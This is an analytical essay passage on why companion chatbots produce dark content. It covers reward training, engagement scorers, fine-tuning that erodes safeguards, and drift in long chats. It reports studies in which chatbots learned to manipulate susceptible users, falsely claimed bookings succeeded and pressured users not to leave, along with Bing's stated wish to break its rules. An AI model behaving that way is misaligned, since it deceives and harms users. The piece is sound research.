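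Suppose a threat has a probability of one in 2,000 after pretraining. If r/β is −7 for threats and about zero for everything else, post-training reduces this to roughly one in 2.2 million. But if the developer trained mostly on dialogues with a helpful assistant, r/β might be only −1 for a threat from a fictional innkeeper, which leaves the probability at about one in 5,400. Two chatbots with the same pretraining could easily differ this much in roleplay while appearing equally safe as assistants.

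Several findings suggest that suppression is uneven. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 examples that its method ranked as most damaging to the model's safeguards. The model then complied much more often with requests for adult content and disinformation, but no more often with requests involving physical harm. If companion models lose their safeguards in the same way, users would see more sexual content than encouragement of violence. This fits the many complaints about unwanted advances, although users' demand for sexual roleplay could also explain them.

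*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research on why safeguards are fragile. Later fine-tuning quickly pulls a model back towards its pretraining, and safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. That is enough to produce a refusal, since a model usually refuses straight away. In roleplay, a character such as Tomas may ladle out the soup and look at the snow for three sentences before he threatens anyone, and by then safety training may have little effect.

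Latitude's more recent work provides a commercial example. According to AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer-12B*, players kept complaining that modern models were "too nice" and never let them fail or die. The company blamed post-training and decided to train a model that would put players in danger again. It started with a base model called Nemo and trained it on adventures generated by two language models, one acting as the narrator and the other as one of five types of player. Each adventure ended when the main character died or the text reached about 8,000 tokens. The resulting model, Wayfarer, has a pessimistic tone, and its characters fail often.

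The company doesn't report how often its own model or other models turn stories dark, and players who choose Wayfarer are asking for danger. Still, its experience suggests that post-training largely determines how much of the darkness in the training text appears in the stories. Players complained about violence they hadn't asked for in AI Dungeon's early years, and about too little violence later.

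### What the companies have disclosed

To test these ideas on a real companion app, researchers would need to know what its model was trained on. Character.AI has published little about this. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by defence lawyers, quotes the company's statement that its models were "built and trained from the ground up with conversation in mind". According to ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy*, the company's policy allows it to train on publicly available information from the internet, and it can also use people's chats and voice recordings. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes a family of in-house models called Kaiju. The company has since moved away from these, so even full disclosure about its current models might reveal little about the ones in the earlier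 lawsuits.

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI created a risk of harmful or adult content by using models "trained on vast, uncurated internet data sets". The complaint also alleges that the founders knew Google had declined to release similar models because of such risks. The allegation about the data may be true, but the passage doesn't name a dataset or connect any training text to a particular message. The dispute is over "uncurated", since "vast" would describe the training data of almost any large language model.

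Chai AI, which runs another character-chat platform, advertises a dataset of more than 4 billion messages between users and bots, and models "optimized for entertainment". When a company trains on its users' chats, a dark scene that one person requested can make similar scenes more likely for users who didn't ask for them.

Meta has been more open about the characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that began as Llama 3.1. The team trained the model on real users' chats after filtering them for privacy and safety and removing near-duplicates. They also limited each character to 3 per cent of the conversations, which would stop a popular villain from dominating the data. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones.

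Annotators were always asked whether a reply was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern, while their other questions changed over time. Neither of these two questions would catch a character who introduced something the user didn't want. Meta had separate safety procedures, but the training had no check for such behavior that was as constant as the check for needless refusals.

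A California law, AB 2013, may provide more information. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, developers had to publish documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026, and must do so again for each later release. The documentation must cover the sources, the types of content and any modifications. It could show that a company had used erotic fiction or old roleplay logs, but linking that text to a particular harmful reply would still take an experiment.

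## Do rewards for approval and engagement teach chatbots to escalate?

After training on texts, a model also learns from scores given to its own replies. These scores can reflect approval or engagement. Approval is what people say they like, through star ratings, a thumbs-up or the choice of one reply over another. Engagement is how much they use the product, which companies track with measures such as session length, messages sent and return visits. The two often rise together, but a satisfied user may close the app, while an angry one may keep sending messages to argue.

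Rewards for either approval or engagement could teach a chatbot to escalate. If users give high ratings to characters who are jealous lovers, or if threats keep people typing, training on those signals could make jealousy and threats more common, even in chats where nobody wanted them.

### How a reward changes a model

In this kind of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict people's ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several criteria for scoring ChatGPT's replies, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each score affects how the finished model behaves.

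The usual objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(P_new ‖ P_start)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a reply and r(x, y) is the reply's score. E means the average over many conversations, with the new model writing the replies. P_start stands for the model's probabilities before this training and P_new for its probabilities afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are:

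KL(P_new ‖ P_start) = Σ_y P_new(y | x) × log [P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the new model writes more replies that the old one rarely wrote. β controls how strongly training penalizes that change, so a high β keeps the model close to where it started. If β is very low, the model may drift into odd text that happens to score well.

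Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the probabilities that maximise this objective. It multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a jealous outburst starts with a probability of 1 per cent and scores 2β more than any alternative, ideal training raises its probability to about 7 per cent.

When a chatbot is trained for approval or engagement, what the user asked for matters only if the score depends on it. Training therefore makes unrequested content more likely if it scores well.

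### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users to find out what a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safeguards. Another language model played the users and rated the conversations. The training method, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each conversation. The researchers repeated the chatting, rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

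| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Travel booking | A request for a booking, which then fails | Lie that it succeeded, or discourage the trip |
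| Politics | A question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In three of the settings, the user introduced the subject, so the chatbot was complying or escalating. The booking assistant came closer to initiating harmful behaviour. After a failed booking, it sometimes asked, unprompted, whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, and raising doubts about the trip let it avoid admitting one.

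A reward can therefore produce unrequested content even if users don't particularly enjoy it. In roleplay, a chatbot might learn to start quarrels because they distract users from holes in the plot. That example is conjecture, but the booking assistant learned something similar.

At first, every simulated user responded well to the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy-style conversations, so they divided the users in them into two groups. Susceptible users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, and the others gave good ratings to sound advice. Each user's background hinted at their character, for example that they were gullible or independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. It could still identify susceptible users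 when their background didn't describe them as gullible.

Suppose a chatbot earns one point for each satisfied user, and 2 users in every 100 are susceptible to harmful encouragement and respond well to it, while the other 98 dislike it. The chatbot earns 2 points if it encourages everyone, 98 if it encourages no one, and 100 if it encourages only the susceptible users. Training on average ratings therefore discourages a harmful habit that most users dislike, but rewards it if the chatbot limits it to users who respond well.

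Standard tests largely missed the problem. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

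The same training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and no real person took part. When the researchers tried training over up to ten turns, it became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm beyond the short version. The experiment shows that approval can teach a chatbot to single out vulnerable users, but it didn't test how such a chatbot would behave hours into a romance.

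### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. It said the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Validating a doubt is compliance, since the user supplied the doubt, but fuelling anger is closer to step 3 of the scale, where the user sets the scene and the chatbot escalates it.

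The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's leaves more room for other causes.

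The new reward also may not have been the only cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the March version, which the company had just restored. If that version was also too sycophantic, undoing the April update removed only part of the problem.

Engagement also played a role in the choice between versions. Engineers had made many candidates and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone warned that HH seemed off and was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company released it anyway. A company can therefore make a chatbot more engaging without putting engagement into the training objective, by making several models and releasing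 the one that users return to most.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. A new instruction can thus suppress behaviour that came from training. So if a chatbot stops making threats after a company rewrites its prompt, outsiders can't conclude that the old prompt caused them. OpenAI's earlier statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to both training and prompts.

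The company also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A thumbs-up records what someone thought of a reply at the time, so it misses any change of mind after they act on the advice.

### Goblins nobody asked for

In the best-documented case of a reward producing unrequested content, the content was harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A later model mentioned them even more often.

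Most mentions of goblins came from a setting called "Nerdy", which gave ChatGPT a playful personality. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of all replies but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies.

The system prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains some of this but not why the creatures became more common with successive models. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to replies with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Although OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, at nearly the same relative rate.

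Some of the model's replies, including ones that mentioned goblins, then went into its later training data. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

Menace could spread in the same way. If a company rewarded intensity in its vampire characters, its innkeepers might become more intense too. In a chat with Tomas, that could look like step 1, with nothing in the context to explain the threat. But the Nerdy reward was for a style, not for approval or engagement. Also, a chatbot's safeguards don't discourage goblins, whereas a reward that favoured threats would usually have to overcome training against them.

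### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai, which runs a platform for chatting with characters, tested engagement directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's live tests with a 6-billion-parameter model. Chai's researchers had trained the model further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

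For every turn, the model wrote four candidate replies. A smaller model, the scorer, estimated how engaging each one was, and the user saw only the reply with the highest score. The chatbot itself did not change, so all the improvement came from choosing among replies it could already write.

The scorer had learned from records of earlier chats. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message. A scorer of this sort, trained on 12 million examples, made conversations about 51 per cent longer than they were without one. A scorer that predicted whether users would ask for a different reply lengthened them by 21 per cent, and scorers trained on star ratings lengthened them by between 1 and 10 per cent.

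The researchers also followed new users for 30 days. The table compares three scorers with the same chatbot without a scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Length of conversations | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

When users ask a chatbot for another reply, they are mildly disapproving of the one they got. Choosing replies to avoid such requests barely lengthened conversations, but it did more to bring users back than choosing them by predicting whether users would keep talking. Longer conversations and return visits are both forms of engagement, but they can conflict, so a company that wants users to return next month has reason to avoid replies that merely provoke an answer today.

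Irvine and colleagues didn't measure harmful content, so their tests don't show whether the chosen replies were darker. Their labelling gives some reason for concern, because a user who answers a threat with "What are you doing?" counts as continuing the conversation, whether alarmed or delighted. But a threatened user may also leave or ask for another reply, which would teach the scorer to avoid threats. Whether the scorer learns to favour or avoid threats overall depends on the users.

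### Best of four

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of reply could matter. Suppose 5 per cent of candidate replies are dark and the scorer always prefers a dark one. The user then sees a dark reply whenever at least one of the four candidates is dark:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ = 18.5 per cent

If the scorer always ranks dark replies last, the user sees one only when all four candidate replies are dark, which happens about six times in a million. Depending on how the scorer ranks dark replies, the same software could almost quadruple the number users see or nearly eliminate them.

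More candidates increase the effect. With sixteen, the share of dark replies in the example rises to 56 per cent. Irvine and colleagues tried sixteen and found that conversations were about 14 per cent longer than with four, but they kept four because sixteen cost more and took longer.

However, choosing among four replies can make a dark reply at most four times as likely. If the model would write a threat once in a million replies, users will see it at most four times in a million. The scorer matters more for content that the model already writes fairly often. A dark reply with a probability of one in 1,000 has an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 200 turns. That rises to about 55 per cent if the model writes four replies each turn and the scorer always picks the dark one when it appears.

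Training has no such limit. If a threat scored 7β higher than ordinary replies, ideal training would raise its probability from one in a million to about one in 900. In practice, the model would have to write the threat during training before anyone could score it, and at one in a million it might never do so.

Users also can't tell from the chat that a reply was chosen from several candidates, because the rejected ones never appear on screen. A user who regenerates a reply at least knows that there were others.

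### When users say goodbye

Goodbyes are a useful test of the engagement hypothesis because the user wants to leave and the company benefits if they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps responded to them. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional pressure to stay.

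They found it in 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

Most of the pressure was mild. In 128 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and in 79 it acted hurt. But in 50 replies the character refused to let the user go, in one example by grabbing the user's arm.

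These 50 replies resemble Tomas bolting the door when his guest mentions the car. They fit step 2 because the user had said they were leaving, which is a cue, but had not asked for such a reply. The evidence is better than a screenshot because the researchers had the whole conversation. However, they did not control the character definitions on most of the apps, and a reply would belong in step 4 if the definition called for a possessive lover.

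It is less clear whether engagement rewards caused the pressure. Chai had published its method for choosing engaging replies, yet it had the lowest rate of pressure among the five apps. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rewarding engagement simply increased the pressure, but the comparison is weak because the apps have different characters and users, and Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. The models could also have learned the behaviour from fiction, where lovers beg each other not to go. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause was optimisation, the developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning.

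Flourish is a public benefit corporation with a mental health product, so its business model differs from the others'. But its character and probably its instructions differ too, so the comparison doesn't settle the question either.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six scripted replies, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

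| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

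All five forms of pressure kept people in the conversation longer. Anger explained part of the extra messages in every group, and curiosity explained the effect when the companion had one more thing to say. Enjoyment didn't explain it. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. When the character grabbed them, some participants replied with lines like "Are you threatening me?"

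A scorer that counts further messages would rate that question as a success. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding engagement could favour coercive replies over a polite goodbye. A scorer that predicts whether people will come back might not favour the question, because it made people much more inclined to abandon the app.

The curious hook brought in more than twice as many messages as the grabbed arm. It also left people less inclined to quit than the grabbed arm did, and no more inclined than a neutral farewell did. A company that optimised well for engagement should therefore end up with such hooks more often than restraint. In the five apps, hooks of this kind appeared in 58 replies, only slightly more than the 50 with some form of restraint. This is mild evidence against the idea that effective optimisation produced the replies.

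The size of the effect partly depends on the comparison. The neutral farewell in the first experiment wished the user a peaceful day and left nothing to answer, while announcing "one more thing" almost requires an answer. A harmless question about tomorrow's plans might do the same, but the researchers didn't test one. The participants were also paid volunteers meeting the companion for the first time. In a third experiment, the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but both are very short compared with a long relationship.

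### What companies measure

Companion apps and, increasingly, general assistants earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a business reason to care about engagement. By April 2025, OpenAI was treating the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that its new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

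A spokesperson for the company defended the measure by saying that people come back to a chatbot because it is useful, which is often true. But a lonely person may also come back because they find the chatbot hard to leave, and return visits alone don't show which is the case. In a month-long study with 981 participants, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

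The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI designed its characters "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The complaint also alleges that the company tracked use by age group and collected chat content and session metrics for analytics, personalisation and making money. Much of the internal company material it cites is blacked out in the version filed in January 2026. These allegations don't establish that the company trained a model to maximise session length, or that such training produced any of the messages in the complaint.

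In the earlier family suits, too, no court examined how the company had trained its models, because the cases were settled without a trial. Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement filings contain no admission of liability.

Character.AI's safety changes provide a rough natural experiment. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* cites a 404 Media report that some of these changes had made the characters less compelling and that users were leaving. If so, the restricted content had kept at least some people engaged. But the changes also removed things that users had chosen, so they are weak evidence about content users hadn't asked for. The same article cites researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, who suggest that companies may make certain design choices to keep people talking. The researchers recommend giving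 users more natural ways out of a conversation.

### Why agreement is easier to explain than initiation

Training on user approval explains well why chatbots agree with people. A user who gets support for an opinion may press thumbs-up, and the next model trained on such ratings will be more supportive. But most people would dislike an unexpected threat, so training on their ratings should make threats rarer. Gemini's message telling a student to die is especially hard to explain by rewards for approval or engagement, since it neither pleased him nor gave him a reason to continue his homework.

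Rewards for approval and engagement could teach chatbots to escalate because users reward initiative. Character.AI users have complained about characters that no longer take initiative, and a roleplay partner that surprises people will often get better ratings than one that waits for instructions. Training chatbots to surprise users could also increase unwelcome surprises, unless the ratings penalise them strongly enough.

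Rewards for approval may teach chatbots to escalate, because unhappy users don't always rate what they dislike. Suppose 2 per cent of an app's users enjoy being threatened, and 90 per cent of these choose brooding characters, as do 10 per cent of everyone else. Only about 16 per cent of the people talking to brooding characters then enjoy threats. If everybody rated every reply, training would favour threats only if these users' approval counted more than five times as much as the others' dislike. But if those who dislike threats close the app instead, the ratings will come mostly from those who enjoy them. The chatbot could then learn to threaten anyone who picks a brooding character, including the majority who wanted the character to be sad.

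This may explain some cases at step 2, where the model could be responding to a cue that it had learned to associate with other people's tastes, but it hasn't been shown. On Chai, 84 per cent of ratings were the maximum four stars and under 2 per cent were one star, which could mean that users were happy or that unhappy users didn't leave ratings.

Training for engagement could reward disturbing content even if that content eventually drives users away. Some of the long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had deleted a companion or left an app because of such content, and participants in the farewell study expected to do the same. A sensible company would not choose to lose customers this way, but it could do so unintentionally if it scored replies only by the next one or two messages. Those scores would not reflect a user leaving a week later, and the company might not notice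 the loss if new users kept arriving.

Rewards for engagement would explain some kinds of harm better than others. Flirtation, jealousy and clinging plausibly prolong a chat, so these rewards could explain why a companion chatbot tries to keep its user from leaving or from seeing other people. Insults are less likely to prolong a chat, unless the user stays to argue. Encouraging suicide is against any company's long-term interest in keeping users. A reward based on short-term engagement might still favour it if the exchange was intense enough, but there is no direct evidence that one did.

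### From a motive to a cause

Showing that optimisation for approval or engagement caused a harmful reply requires evidence that the company benefited from approval or engagement, measured it, and used the measure to train the model or choose its replies. It also requires evidence that the resulting scores favoured that kind of reply over the alternatives, and that the reply would have been less likely without those scores.

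Critics often establish the first two steps and assume the rest. Chai's paper documents the third step for a 2023 chatbot, but it doesn't document the fourth or fifth for anything harmful. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update covers most of the steps for agreement, although the company made several changes at once. The goblin investigation comes closest to covering every step, because the company could inspect the scores and compare replies with and without the creature words. However, it involved a different kind of reward and a harmless output.

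Outsiders would need the same kind of access to test the hypothesis on the messages in the Kentucky complaint. If Character.AI used a scorer in 2025 and still has it, the company could run it on the reply that insulted a user's body and on other replies the model might have written. A higher score for the insult would support the hypothesis, while a lower score would suggest that the scorer had been making such replies less likely and that the cause lay elsewhere.

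## What does the length of a conversation change?

Training shapes a model before anyone talks to it, but the context grows with every message. Some of the oddest chatbot behaviour on record came late in long sessions, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. A long session may contain a harmful reply simply because it contains many replies. Alternatively, each reply may become riskier as the conversation grows, which would be context drift, a change in behaviour that comes from the growing conversation alone.

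### Bing in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a new chatbot for its Bing search engine with a limited group of users. On Valentine's Day, the journalist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. Roose reports in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the chatbot called itself Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and wrote that it wanted to break its makers' rules. It also declared, "out of nowhere", that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes Roose as writing that he tried to deflect or change the subject, but the chatbot kept returning to its love for him for much of the next hour.

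The declaration belongs at step 1 or 2 of the scale. The conversation had become personal, which is a cue of sorts, but by his account Roose hadn't asked for romance. The hour of pestering is easier to explain, because the first declaration stayed in the context and set a precedent for more. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot, Sydney, had already rattled users before the launch.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't match its intended tone. Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

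The second explanation concerns what the user writes more than how long the session lasts. It fits a quarrel better than Roose's conversation, since a model that simply reflected his tone should have dropped the subject when he did. But Microsoft wasn't responding to his account, because according to GeekWire, the company published its post the night before his account appeared.

Within days, Microsoft announced in another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Only about 1 per cent of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, so the limit made little difference to most people. Microsoft soon raised it to six turns and planned to raise it further. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot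 told me to leave my wife* that the complaint he heard most often about chatbots was that they were too boring.

Microsoft's cap on chat turns could have helped test whether longer sessions make hostile replies more likely, but the company's posts don't give the rate of hostile replies per message. The cap limited sessions much more tightly than daily use, so someone could still have 50 turns in a day by holding ten short conversations. If every reply carried the same risk, those 50 turns would be as likely to produce a hostile reply as 50 turns in one sitting. A fall in the rate after the cap would therefore have pointed to session length. But Microsoft was also making other improvements every day, so even a clear fall would have had several possible causes.

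### More turns, or more risk in each turn

A longer chat is more likely to include a harmful reply even if the model gets no worse as the chat goes on. If every reply has a 0.4 per cent chance of being harmful, the same calculation as for regenerated replies gives about a 4 per cent chance of at least one harmful reply in 10 turns and 33 per cent in 100.

With context drift, the risk depends on the turn. If hₜ is the chance that turn t brings the first harmful reply, given that none has come before, the chance of at least one in n turns becomes:

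1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The table compares the constant risk with an invented one that starts at the same level and rises by 0.02 percentage points every turn.

| | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at turn 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Risk at turn 100 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| At least one harmful reply in turns 1–10 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| At least one in turns 91–100, if none before | 3.9% | 21% |
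| At least one in all 100 turns | 33% | 75% |

Drift and the effect of having more chances are hard to tell apart in the first ten turns. The total over 100 turns doesn't identify drift either, because a constant risk of 1.4 per cent per turn would also give about 75 per cent. To separate them, a researcher would take all the chats that had reached a given turn without a harmful reply and find the share that got their first one at that turn. If that share stays level from turn to turn, more chances are enough to explain the harm. If it rises among otherwise similar chats, the risk per turn is growing. Only the first harmful reply should count, since it makes later ones more likely whatever the chat's length.

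In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues recommend a similar approach for mental health tests, in which researchers estimate how many turns pass before the first high-risk cue under different system settings. The full distribution of turn counts is more useful than the average. With a constant risk of 0.4 per cent per turn, the first harmful reply comes after 250 turns on average, which could easily be mistaken for a problem that takes 250 turns to develop.

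### How early text could lose its influence

One proposed cause of drift is that early instructions count for less as text piles up. For each new token, components of the model called attention heads spread weights over all the earlier tokens, and each head's weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of one head's attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

If an attention head spread its attention evenly across the context, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get half of it in a context of 400 tokens but only 5 per cent in a context of 4,000. A rule against threats, or a line that makes a character gentle, could lose influence in this way as the conversation grows.

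In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted the share of attention on the prompt for one attention head in LLaMA2-7B, a small Meta model. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Their theoretical explanation, based on a simplified model, is that the chatbot's own text stays close to what its prompt set up, while the user's messages bring in something new. If so, a long monologue by the character should weaken the prompt less than the same amount of text in many short exchanges.

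Another possible cause is that the model follows the pattern of its own earlier replies. A long run of kind replies should make harmful content less likely. The pattern becomes dangerous when each reply is slightly harsher than the last, because the model can continue the trend and write something harsher than anything before it.

The third cause is the software around the model. A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, and an app may use much less than the full window to save money. When a chat outgrows the available space, the app has to cut or summarise old turns. With 8,000 tokens for the conversation and 200 per turn, the earliest turns start to disappear after turn 40. If the user asked for a cosy story in turn 3 and quarrelled with Tomas in turn 30, for a while the context will include the quarrel but not the request. A summary could cause a similar problem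 if it included the quarrel and left out the reconciliation.

Cutting is the easiest of the three to check, because the behaviour should change around the point where the text disappears and change back when the text is restored.

### Instructions that wear off

Li and colleagues also ran one of the early experiments on drift. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one copy might have to always answer in French, and the other might have to be very happy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions less and less as the conversation went on. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

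The chatbots also began to follow each other's instructions without ever having seen them. They must have picked them up from the messages, much as Microsoft thought Bing picked up the tone of its users. In a roleplay, a user who writes tense prose could make a character tense without asking for it. The prose would still be a cue, so this would be step 2 at most.

The researchers then tried to prevent drift by raising the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k at 0.8, a share of 5 per cent becomes about 9 per cent. The chatbot followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. This result supports the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to the prompt might reduce drift whatever its cause. Li and colleagues themselves describe the falling attention and the drift as occurring together.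 Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, especially in later turns, but took up space in the context.

These models are now very old, and failing to write in French is very different from threatening someone. The experiment mainly showed that an instruction can lose its effect within a few turns, well before the context window is full.

### Getting lost by the second turn

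A later paper, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chatbots solve problems less well when users explain them bit by bit. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems. They got the full instructions at once in one version, while in another a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces.

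When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The models also kept most of their ability when the pieces came in separate messages. Their best runs got only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues trace much of the problem to early guesses. The models filled in missing details, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied information that contradicted it. In one test that helps separate this from forgetting, the user repeated all the information in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 93.0 when given the full instructions at the start. The final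 message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap probably came from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

Something similar could happen in fiction, where users rarely state the genre. A model that mistakes an early remark for the opening of a thriller may write a sinister reply and then build on it, even if the user returns to an ordinary scene. This is only an analogy, because nobody in these experiments was writing a story.

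The study provides little evidence about the effect of length, though it is often cited to show that long conversations are dangerous. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models got lost with only two pieces, and further splitting made no great difference. The problem seems to arise between one turn and two rather than grow steadily with each turn. If harmful replies followed the same pattern, the risk per turn would be much the same at turn 10 and turn 100, and a longer chat would increase the total risk only because it has more turns.

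Two papers suggest that the weakness isn't inherent to conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. Their method for reducing these misreadings recovered much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to give the same answers when instructions arrived piecemeal as when they arrived all at once. The trained models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. Chen and colleagues note that without such training, even leading models still perform worse over several turns than in one.

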